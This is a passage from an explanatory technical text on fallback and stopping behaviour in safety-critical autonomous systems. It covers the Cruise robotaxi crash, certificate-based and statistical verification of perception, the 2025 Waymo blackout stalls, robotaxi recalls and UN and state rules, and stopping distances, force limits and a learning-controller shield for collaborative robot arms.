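Staying put can also cause harm. The car blocks a lane, another driver may run into it, and Cruise's robotaxis had already angered city officials by obstructing emergency crews. The better response depends on how likely each mistake is and how much harm it does. Suppose that driving on with a person underneath is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a city lane for a few minutes. The car should then stay put whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds one in 1,000, even if a side impact is by far the most likely explanation. From Exponent's description, Cruise's software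 seems to have acted on its single best estimate of the impact, however uncertain that estimate was.

Such a rule would leave many more cars standing in the road after minor bumps. Somebody would have to choose the ratio, and it would be lower on a motorway, where a stationary car can get people killed. Neither recall filing lists the other collisions after which the updated car stays put, so outsiders cannot tell how far Cruise changed the balance between staying put and moving.

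### Why a proof of the manoeuvre would not have helped

The proof shows that the pull-over is safe if its precondition P is true of x, the real state of the road. The switch can only check P for x̂, the state that the car's sensors and software report. Applying the proof to the car therefore requires an assumption about perception, that P(x) is true whenever P(x̂) is.

Engineers can often handle an error in a measured distance by adding a margin. If the sensors on the braking car in the first section may overstate the gap by up to 1 m, the proof still works if the switch subtracts 1 m from every reading. There is no comparable margin for mistaking a frontal impact for a side impact. The robotaxi's software made that mistake, and pulling over was the intended response to a side impact.

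The model behind a proof may be unable to represent the real situation. The pull-over model has no pedestrians, so its precondition cannot exclude the case where a person is under the car. More careful work on the theorem would not reveal this omission.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning the system worked as designed but the design was inadequate.

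### Certified Control: no movement without evidence

One response is to make the main controller justify its actions with sensor data. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argued that the Simplex architecture guards against the wrong weakness in a driverless car, because the main controller and the fallback both rely on the same perception software, which is more complicated and error-prone than either controller.

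Giving the switch its own simple perception software doesn't solve this. In falling snow, a lidar receives many reflections from snowflakes. If the switch brakes whenever a certain share of the reflections comes from nearby, it will either brake for snow or miss a motorcycle, which produces only a small share of the reflections. Software that can tell snow from a motorcycle is hard to verify.

Jackson and colleagues' solution, like Sha's sorting example, relies on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. The main controller proposes an action and submits a *certificate*, a selection of sensor readings, to show that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings digitally, so the controller can omit readings but cannot invent them. A small, verified checker examines the certificate and, if the evidence is insufficient, blocks the action or substitutes a safer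 one.

The main example is a certificate for driving straight ahead. Each lidar reading shows that the line between the sensor and the reflecting point is clear. The controller discards the readings it attributes to snow and submits the rest to a checker, which tests whether all the points are at least a stopping distance away, cover the full width and height of the lane, and have small enough gaps between them. If no gap is more than 10 cm wide or 20 cm high, any obstacle larger than that in both directions would block at least one of the lines, so no such obstacle can be within the stopping distance.

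The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow. The checker let the car continue through the confetti when the road beyond the confetti was clear. They then made the controller wrongly discard readings from thin plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. This left a hole in the certificate, and the checker rejected it.

The checker had 32 lines of code and the controller software had 2,162. Most of the difference comes from two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 of the controller's lines were specific to making certificates, but an engineer verifying the controller would have to account for the libraries too. Jackson and colleagues proved the checker correct by hand and used an automatic solver to confirm the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

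The guarantee does not cover tall, thin objects or anything else that fits through the gaps. The checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It still relies on the sensors, and a bug in the controller can prevent a valid certificate from arriving, which stops the car on an empty road. Jackson and colleagues accept that this is a problem when the intervention is itself risky.

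The 2021 certificate might not have stopped the Cruise robotaxi, because it concerns the lane ahead and the woman was under the car. A certificate for moving again after a collision would have to show that the space around the wheels and under the body was clear. Cruise's lidars had no good view of that space, so a controller that required this certificate could not have produced the evidence, and the car would have remained stopped.

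The approach is attractive mainly because the car stays still when information is missing, whereas Cruise's software acted on a guess. But it works only if designers also require certificates for fallback manoeuvres that involve driving and realise that the space under the car needs checking.

### Statistical bounds on perception error

Another approach is to measure how wrong perception tends to be and account for that error in the proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) does this with conformal prediction, a statistical method, followed by reachability analysis.

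Suppose engineers record 999 drives, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the next drive comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones, there is at least a 95% probability that its largest error will not exceed the 950th value. The engineers then use this value as the worst-case limit in a reachability analysis. If the analysis finds no unsafe state, the drive is safe with at least 95% probability.

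A single limit for the whole drive is often too pessimistic, because perception is much worse in some places than in others. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into regions and calculate a limit for each. The regions share the permitted 5% chance of failure, so five regions could have 1% each. An optimisation program chooses the boundaries and shares to keep the limits tight where errors would most weaken the proof.

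The tests covered two small problems, with 4,000 recorded runs for each. In the first, a neural network used blurred images to estimate the position of a simulated car on a hill. With seven regions, the reachable sets were about a fifth smaller than with the best version of an earlier method, which sets limits by time instead of by place. The computation took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method.

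The second problem was a model of a small racing car that uses lidar to take a corner. With nine regions, the analysis proved that the car stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls, compared with 19.99 cm for the earlier method. The perception errors stayed within the limits in 97.5% of the test runs. The computation took about 212 hours for five seconds of driving.

The guarantee depends on the model of the car's motion, which leaves out skidding in the racing example, and on future drives resembling the recorded ones. The blurred images did not invalidate the proof because the recorded runs contained the same blur.

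A 95% guarantee is also far too weak for a robotaxi. This method needs at least 1/α − 1 recorded runs to guarantee a failure probability of at most α. That is 19 runs for 5%, but about 10 million for one failure in 10 million drives, and dividing the states into regions raises the number further.

Rare situations are the hardest case. If no recorded run entered a region, Geng and colleagues merge it with the neighbouring region that has the lowest error limit. The overall probability still holds, because new drives will seldom enter the unvisited region either. But merging does not protect someone in the rare situation, such as a pedestrian whom another car has just thrown into the lane. The method also needs errors that can be measured as numbers, but Cruise's software confused two kinds of collision.

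### Scoring the fallback

In June 2026, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues proposed extending ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for dealing with malfunctions, to measure how well a fallback performs in practice (*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*). The standard rates hazards partly by "controllability", the chance that a driver can prevent harm by reacting in time. Because a robotaxi has no driver, they propose "transferability", the car's ability to hand over to a fallback and reach a safe state in time without creating new hazards.

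For each demand on the fallback, engineers would record how long the car took to detect the problem, when the fallback started, when the car reached its stopped state and where it stopped. They would also report the fallback's success rate per demand with a confidence interval, along with the conditions, the type of fault, the scene and the time allowed. These results place the fallback in a class from T0, a seamless handover, to T3, no usable fallback. The class depends on the lower end of the confidence interval, so a few successful tests are not enough to earn a good one. Shinde and colleagues leave the numerical thresholds to be set for each kind of vehicle and operating condition.

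Cruise's robotaxi would have done well on several of these measures. It detected the collision at once, started its pullover manoeuvre 1.83 s after contact and came to its final stop in the outermost lane at 8.8 s. It would have failed only the requirement to create no new hazard. An evaluation based on the software's own record of events could miss that failure, because the software never identified the woman under the car. The testers would need an independent record, such as footage from an outside camera.

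They would also need to test the case where a person is under the car. Suppose this happens in one of every 1,000 collisions. A test of 300 randomly chosen collisions would then have a 74% chance of including no such case. If all 300 pull-overs succeeded, the engineers could report with 95% confidence a success rate of at least 99%, even though the fault remained.

Shinde and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring a separate result for each type of scene and fault. They also compare the class claimed for the design with the class that tests support. If Cruise had claimed T1 (a reliable fallback with reduced performance) but tests with a person under the car had supported only T3, the two-class gap would have invalidated the claim until Cruise changed the design or the operating conditions.

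The measure would therefore have exposed the fault only if somebody had thought of this scenario. Shinde and colleagues recommend fault-injection tests, in which engineers deliberately cause a failure, but no component of Cruise's car had failed, so there was no failure to imitate. The engineers would have had to put a dummy under the car and make the software report a side impact, though one such test would probably have been enough to expose the fault.

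## Robotaxis that stop in the street: Waymo, emergency services and the rules of 2026

Cruise changed its software in 2023 so that its robotaxis would more often stay where they were after a collision. Robotaxis also commonly stop and wait for help when their software can't reliably determine how to proceed, which is hard to fault for one car on a quiet street. But during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis stood still for two minutes or longer 1,593 times within eleven hours. Some were in the way of an ambulance, fire crews and buses.

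### The power cut in San Francisco

A fire at a substation left nearly a third of the city without electricity, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and drivers take turns. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's public account, reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, though, the car sends a request to Waymo's remote assistance team to confirm that it may cross, and waits for a person to answer.

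Waiting is a fallback that keeps the car out of the intersection while the software's confidence is low. The remote helper decides when the main controller may continue. The weak point of this fallback is that it relies on a helper answering soon.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the state's two robotaxi regulators, that requests for confirmation rose far above normal at about 5 pm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the account of the city's fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines the two accounts.

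| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| 17:00 | Requests for confirmation start to outrun the remote team |
| 17:14 | Dispatchers send an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
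| 17:32 | Dispatchers send crews to a fire near Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocks one of them |
| 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |

An increase in demand of less than half can cause a backlog like this. Suppose 20 helpers each need 30 seconds per request, so they answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, hardly any car waits long. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait seven and a half minutes. The stopped cars also add to congestion, which Waymo lists among the causes of further stops.

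Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm, so the 1,593 long stops averaged almost two per car. The Commission counts a stop if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and that more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. It also wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that figure is the number of stops.

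The 96% figure counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. Waymo released the totals but not how long each stop lasted or where it happened. At first it kept the totals confidential too (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

Koopman, who examined the Cruise crash, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. That description fits what happened after 5 pm but does not explain the car at the substation, which was in the firefighters' way more than two and a half hours before the backlog began.

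### How the same stop affects different people

A passenger in a stopped robotaxi mostly loses time. Waymo advises passengers to stay seated and belted, although they may get out if they think it best. Its support staff contact them when the software detects an interrupted trip. The advice to stay is sensible as long as no other vehicle hits the car, since getting out in the middle of a dark intersection could be more dangerous than the ride.

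People behind the car lose time too, and there can be many more of them. Stopped Waymo cars blocked the city's buses and trams in seven reported incidents, one of which delayed a bus or tram by 41 minutes. If it was carrying 40 people, they lost a combined total of about 27 hours.

Delays to fire and ambulance crews are dangerous in themselves. The fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from 8 am that day, compared with 507 on an average day. When a driverless car blocks the way, each step in moving it takes a person away from the emergency. According to SFMTA, somebody from the crew first gets out and tries hand signals. If those fail, the crew talks to the company through the car's external speaker. If remote staff can't move the car either, they may release it for a firefighter to drive away.

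Dispatchers were handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. They also made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, which took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

City officials identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. They believe this is an undercount, because staff had more urgent work than filing reports. They are more worried about the next emergency. A major earthquake could bring gas fires, blocked roads and evacuations, possibly with a much larger fleet on the streets. The city therefore wants regulators to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, joint exercises to test them, and data on where and for how long cars stop.

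By Waymo's account, however, its cars had recognised dark signals in the vast majority of cases, and it told the Commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules. It described the confirmation requests as a precaution from its early deployment that no longer suited the size of its fleet. An internal alert now goes off when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and Waymo can mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests.

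These changes should help in another power cut, but some cars will now cross intersections where the traffic lights are out without a remote helper confirming first. Whether that is safe depends on how often helpers used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo did not report in its filing. The changes also would not be enough if the mobile network failed. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a commentary calling for emergency plans that cover lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff. Its author argues that first responders in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are effectively subsidising the industry.

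### Cars that should have stopped

In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the state's other robotaxi regulator, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one about closed freeway lanes and one about police officers directing traffic (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

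| Problem | Did the software recognise the situation? | What happened to the fallback? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark traffic lights, December 2025 | Mostly | The cars stopped, but help came late | Alerts and information about outages |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Apparently not | It did not keep the cars out | No freeway trips until Waymo has a fix |
| Police directing traffic | Yes, until something hid the officer | The car stopped but did not stay stopped | Software update, completed on 6 November |

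The recall papers list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or injury. In another case, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing freeway traffic with a rolling roadblock. The state's motor vehicle department spoke of an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June, after cars missed ramp closures and construction zones in April and May.

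A better stopping manoeuvre would not have prevented these incidents. The switch starts the fallback only when it detects a problem, and it detects none when the car mistakes a closed lane for an open one. Waymo temporarily shrank its operational design domain. This works better for excluding freeways than for excluding ice, because the car's map shows which roads are freeways, but the car has to detect ice.

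The recall about police signals concerns when a stopped car may move again. In the collision that led to it, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. The software seems to have treated losing sight of the officer as the end of the instruction. Cruise's software likewise lost track of the pedestrian before its robotaxi drove on. It is safer to treat an order to wait as valid until somebody cancels it. But a car following that rule might wait indefinitely after the officer has left, so it also needs a way to check with a person whether the order still applies.

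Software updates do not always fix recognition failures. In November, Claims Journal reported, NHTSA began examining whether a Waymo update from late 2025 had made the cars wait for school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. Most of the violations came after Waymo announced that the fix was in place.

### Fines in California and emergency plans in Texas

California responded to robotaxis blocking emergency crews with a new rule that will penalise companies if their vehicles do so for more than 30 minutes, as Moon (2026) reported in *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders*.

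Of the three cases on 20 December, probably only the ambulance case, with its 40-minute delay, would have exceeded the half-hour limit. At Grant Avenue, the city's record ends 21 minutes after the first message asking robotaxi companies to keep away, when a dispatcher was still on hold. At the substation, firefighters moved the car themselves. If crews usually do that within that time, the company pays nothing even though firefighters moved its car.

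Thirty minutes is also very long in an emergency. The first crew reached the Grant Avenue fire within four minutes of the call. The limit makes sense as a threshold for punishing a company, since a company that exceeds it has little excuse, but it is too long to be a design target for engineers.

Texas put more weight on preparation. After robotaxis blocked first responders there too, the state introduced regulations that require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of robotaxi fleets, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A plan can settle in advance who answers the hotline when hundreds of cars stop at once, while a fine only punishes the failure afterwards. But a plan may not help much until somebody tests it, which is why San Francisco asked for exercises.

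At the federal level, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that indexes regulatory documents on vehicles, lists possible chapters for the update on emergency responders, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. NHTSA is accepting comments until at least July 2027, so final guidance will not come soon.

### What the UN rules ask a manufacturer to show

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules exist in two versions because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's approvals, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement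 that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing all or part of such a regulation into national law or tell the forum why it cannot.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months, so it can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

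Both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in use than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley describes a *safety case* as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence. Together, these must show that the system is free from unreasonable risk. If the evidence does not convince authorities, they can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests.

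A company might claim that a robotaxi waiting at a dark signal creates no unreasonable risk. It could argue that a stopped car does not enter the intersection and that a helper answers before the car obstructs anyone for long. A formal proof could support the first point, and the company's records of response times could support the second. But records from ordinary days would have looked excellent on the morning of 20 December, so a good assessor would ask what happens when every car in a district needs help in the same hour.

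The draft regulation's general standard is that the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", as quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Under the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* that a UN working group is preparing, this phrase is a general point of comparison. Each manufacturer has to explain how it applies the phrase, and no approach is presumed to be better than another.

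The standard is still useful for judging a single car, because we know what a competent driver does when a traffic light is out or an ambulance comes up behind: they wait their turn and go, or pull aside. It is less useful for a fleet. Hundreds of cars that share the same software and call centre can all stop at once when the centre is busy, and human drivers have no equivalent failure to compare this with.

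### In the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot

The UN rules use the term *mitigated risk condition* for the stopped state that BSI's vocabulary calls a minimal risk condition. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain gives the reasons for entering this state: a collision, a fault, a remote shutdown command, leaving the operational design domain, or a human's failure to take over when prompted.

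The rules specify when the car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up. Under draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. It may stop in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot, depending on the situation and what the system can do.

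This freedom is reasonable because no single stopping place is right for every road and every fault. For example, a car with failed steering cannot reach a parking spot. But it also means that stopping in the middle of an intersection can count as success, just as stopping at the kerb can.

Manufacturers have to report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. SAE, an engineering association that writes standards for the car industry, observed in an April 2026 comment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that they do not have to report when a car reaches this condition but stops in an unsafe place. SAE added that the regulation does not define an unsafe place. Nor do manufacturers have to report when a car comes into conflict with other road users on the way. A company whose cars regularly blocked fire station doors could therefore have nothing to report under this item. Other reporting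 duties might cover some of these stops, such as those that lead to a crash.

The working group dealt with only part of this in July. It added situations where a car does not enter a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes, so a manufacturer that promises its cars will stop on the shoulder would have to report a stop in the lane. It removed the passages about the choice of stopping place and postponed deciding what to do when that choice may have contributed to a collision.

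The guidance is still a draft. The group revised it in September 2026 and sought approval to submit it to the World Forum in November, with adoption planned for March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the guidance is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations, so even the final version will not require a manufacturer to prefer stopping on the shoulder to stopping in the lane. That would take an amendment, and Canada has proposed one that would require the system to *select* a mitigated risk condition as well as try to reach it. Britain has listed the definition of the condition and the manufacturer's duties after a stop among the open questions. A new group is due to begin work on such changes in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

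The rules on mitigated risk conditions may not cover a robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic signal, because the car has only paused its trip. Another paragraph of Regulation No. 185, on unreasonable disruption of traffic, may be more relevant, and GlobalAutoRegs lists separate draft guidance on that paragraph.

### Earlier rules assumed a driver in the car

UN Regulation No. 157, which the forum adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed for long periods without further commands from the driver. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, calls it the first regulatory step towards automated driving. The regulation is much more specific about stopping than Regulation No. 185. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system normally waits at least ten seconds before turning on the hazard lights and slowing the car in its lane. It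 aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s² and continues until the car stands still or the driver takes over.

At 130 km/h, the highest speed that a later amendment allows, a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 163 m and nine seconds to stop. It may then be standing in a motorway lane, which is dangerous. The rule allows this partly because a person behind the wheel can usually drive the car away. A robotaxi has nobody behind the wheel, so the same manoeuvre could leave it in the lane until somebody arrives.

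ISO 23793-1, an international standard from 2024, classifies stopping manoeuvres and sets requirements for two simple ones. In a *straight stop*, the car brakes without steering to follow the road, which may be all it can do if its steering control has failed. In an *in-lane stop*, it keeps following its lane while it brakes. Both can leave the car in the way of traffic. The classification still helps with a safety case, because a manufacturer can use it to state which manoeuvre the car will make after each kind of fault and then justify the choice.

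### What a fallback needs besides brakes

The braking car in the first section had finished its task once it stopped in front of the obstacle. The new rules and the events that led to them make stopping only one part of a robotaxi's fallback.

The car first has to choose where to stop. Canada's proposal would explicitly require this, and a manufacturer could hardly comply without ranking the options, for example by preferring a parking spot to the shoulder and the shoulder to the lane. The ranking has to depend on the surroundings, since a free space in front of a fire station is worse than a lane on an empty street. Formal methods can express such a ranking, but people have to choose it. Waymo's cars could evidently stop in better places than the traffic lane, because later that evening the company told its fleet to pull over and park.

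The car also has to be able to move again. Most of the fallbacks in the earlier sections end in a state where it has been proven safe for the car to remain indefinitely, but a car that is blocking an ambulance cannot stay where it is. The Cruise crash and the collision behind the police-signal recall both show the danger of setting off too early, so the condition for leaving the stop has to be specified as carefully as the condition for entering it.

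Remote help can settle many of these doubts, provided designers treat its arrival as an assumption that can fail. Britain has suggested new requirements for how a system should perform when expected remote support does not come. Designers could use the same two-layer design as for the pull-over. The car waits for an answer on the assumption that one will come within, say, a minute. If none comes, a further fallback that needs no helper moves the car to the kerb if the way is clear. Otherwise, the car stays where it is and turns on its hazard lights. The guarantee at this last level is weak, but designers will have chosen it in advance.

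Finally, there is the time limit. In the temporal logic that the Munich group uses for traffic law, California's threshold could become

G( blocks_responder → F≤30 min clear ).

In words, whenever the car is blocking a first responder, it must be out of the way within 30 minutes. This is a liveness requirement with a deadline, like the one for the racing car that had to leave the kerb strip. A car that stands still violates it, even though it satisfies every collision rule in this example. A designer would want a much shorter deadline. The car would also first have to recognise that it is blocking somebody, which is again a task for perception.

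A proof about a single car can't show that the deadline will hold for a fleet, because the model of one car doesn't include a queue. If each of the 829 cars in the blackout area had sent one request at the same moment, the 20 helpers in the earlier example would have needed almost 21 minutes to answer them all. The operator therefore has to work out separately how many helpers and recovery crews it needs for the worst day it can foresee.

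## Robot arms beside people: stopping in time or touching gently

A factory robot arm is rarely in anyone's way when it stops, as a robotaxi can be, but deciding when it should stop is harder because people may work within its reach all day. The arm could crush someone's hand against the table if it never stopped, but stopping whenever somebody came near would leave it little time to work. A definition of safety for such an arm must specify how close it may come to a person while moving and whether it may touch them.

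The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, allows two definitions of safety. Under *speed and separation monitoring*, the arm must stop before a person can reach it. Under *power and force limiting*, the arm may touch a person while moving, as long as force and pressure stay below a limit for that part of the body. The details come from a 2016 supplement, ISO/TS 15066. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports that ISO 10218 was thoroughly revised in February 2025, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the revision incorporates the supplement.

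Part 1 of the standard covers the arm alone, which ISO's *Robotics* (2025) treats as an "incomplete machine". Part 2 covers the finished workplace, including the tool and the surroundings. An arm that can be harmless with a rubber gripper can be dangerous with a blade, so the company that installs it makes many of the safety decisions.

### How far away the arm must stop

Under the first definition, the arm makes a *protective stop*, an automatic halt, when a person comes closer than a minimum distance. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set out the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

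S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves at 1.0 m/s. The arm takes 0.1 s to react and another 0.3 s to stop, and it travels 0.15 m while braking.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement until the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| S_r | The arm's movement before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
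| S_s | The arm's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | How far a hand can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, plus the errors in the measured positions of the person and the arm | 0.10 m |
| S | Required distance | 0.99 m |

The person's movement accounts for almost two thirds of the required distance, so stopping faster helps more than a more accurate sensor. If the arm moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes equally hard, it stops in 0.15 s over about 4 cm, and the required distance falls to 0.59 m. An arm that slows down as somebody approaches can therefore keep working for longer.

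The walking speed is an assumption about people, much like the braking limits in RSS. Somebody running at 3 m/s covers 1.2 m in the 0.4 s the arm needs to stop, and would reach the arm while it was still moving. The 1.6 m/s figure comes from ISO 13855, a standard for placing safety sensors, which also contains a value of 2 m/s, as Drives and Controls explains. At 2 m/s, the required distance is 1.15 m.

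### Three ways to stop

The formula assumes that the arm can stop in a known time and distance, and both depend on how it stops. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Stop category | What the control system does | Effect on an arm that carries a load |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts power to the motors at once | Mechanical brakes stop each joint separately, so the arm can leave its path |
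| 1 | Brakes with the motors, then cuts the power | The arm can stay on its path, and the mechanical brakes then hold it |
| 2 | Brakes with the motors and leaves the power on | The motors hold the load, and the arm can restart at once |

Category 0 depends on the least equipment, so it is the natural choice when the motor control has failed. But a heavy casting keeps pulling on the arm while the brakes engage, and if the same switch cuts power to a magnetic or vacuum gripper, the casting may fall on someone's foot. Category 2 avoids this and saves time, but a separate monitor must check that the arm stays still, because its motors could still move it.

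The load also changes the separation the arm needs from a person. If the casting lengthens the stop in the example to 0.5 s and 0.25 m, the required separation is 1.41 m. An installer who measured the stop with an empty gripper would have allowed 42 cm too little.

### Who decided how hard a robot may press

The second definition requires someone to decide how much force is acceptable. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, did much of the groundwork. Mainz University first surveyed existing research on the body's tolerance of light blows and pressure, and the insurers interpreted the results. KAN, a German body concerned with how standards address workplace safety, also had the Fraunhofer institute IFF in Magdeburg examine research published since 1945 (KAN, 2014).

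DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* reports how Mainz University and the insurers' research institute then measured pain directly. A machine pressed a probe with steadily increasing force against 29 places on each of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, who pushed a button when the pressure began to hurt. The median threshold was 58 N at the pad of the index finger, roughly the weight of 6 kg, and 15 N at the chewing muscle. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 bruises.

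Pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the same fingertip, the most sensitive tenth felt pain at 35 N or less, while the least sensitive tenth felt none below 102 N. DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015) confirms that the standards work used values selected from the distribution. For pressure during clamping, ISO/TS 15066 uses the 75th percentile, so about three quarters of the volunteers had already felt pain at the limit.

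So calling these limits "pain thresholds" makes them sound a little more protective than they are. A committee that wanted to spare nine workers out of ten any pain would have used the 10th percentile. The choice of volunteers also matters, because men and metalworkers tolerated more pressure than the others, and 57 of the 100 volunteers were men and 40 were metalworkers.

Others object that pain is too strict a criterion. Early measurements suggest that bruising and swelling begin at about three times the force that first causes pain. In ISO's simple spring model, peak collision force is proportional to speed, so a limit based on injury would let the arm move about three times as fast. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* allows for both criteria, depending on the collision risk at each workplace. This seems sensible, because a worker who gets bumped every day has a stronger claim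 to painless contact than one who might get bumped once in ten years.

The early limits for impacts rested on even weaker evidence, because they came from the literature and estimated conversion factors. The insurers and Fraunhofer IFF have since also measured impacts on volunteers and submitted the results to the standards committees.

### A shield around a controller that learns

A fallback based on the stopping definition can protect people even while the main controller is still learning. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) simulated a six-joint arm on a workbench where a person was also working. A neural network controlled the arm and learned by trial and error to reach a target position. They placed a *shield* between the network and the motors. The shield is a verified program that combines the switch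 and the fallback of a Simplex architecture.

The network chooses a new position for the joints five times a second. The shield plans a path to that position but releases it only 4 ms at a time. It attaches a fail-safe trajectory to each of these short steps, as the same research group does for cars, except that the arm always brakes along its current path and never swerves.

The shield then computes two reachable sets. One contains every place the person's body could be before the arm comes to rest, assuming no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s. The other contains all the space the arm would pass through during the next step and the braking that follows. The arm takes the step only if the sets do not overlap at any time before it stops. Otherwise, it brakes along the last fail-safe trajectory that passed the check. Because the arm starts at rest, the same induction as for the cars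 covers the whole run, whatever the network has learned.

The shield represents limbs and robot links as capsules (cylinders with rounded ends) to keep the calculation fast, and one check took about 0.5 ms. The fail-safe trajectory is allowed to brake five times as hard as the arm does in normal operation. At that rate, a joint turning at the top speed of 2 radians per second stops in a little over 0.2 s. A person's hand moving at 2 m/s covers about 45 cm in that time.

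Thumm and Althoff trained the network with and without the shield, for 6,000 attempts each. The person's movements came from a recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench. With randomly chosen targets, the unshielded arm hit the person in about 20% of attempts. The shielded arm had no collisions while moving, and both versions reached the target about 65% of the time.

In a second experiment, the safety layer made the main controller more capable as well as safer. The person stood in the direct path to the target, and the shielded arm learned to go around them. The unshielded arm never learned to reach the target and still hit the person in about a quarter of attempts late in training. Because a collision ended the attempt, the unshielded network rarely got far enough to discover a better route.

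About 10% of the shielded attempts with random targets still ended in contact, because the recorded person walked into the stationary arm. Thumm and Althoff call these "safe collisions". They satisfy the specification, which only requires the arm to have stopped, although walking into a metal arm can hurt. As in the example of the car waiting at a red light, whoever is still moving counts as responsible. The experiments used small variations of one recorded movement, so the success rates may not carry over to other tasks, but the proof holds for any movement within the speed limit.

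### Letting the arm touch people

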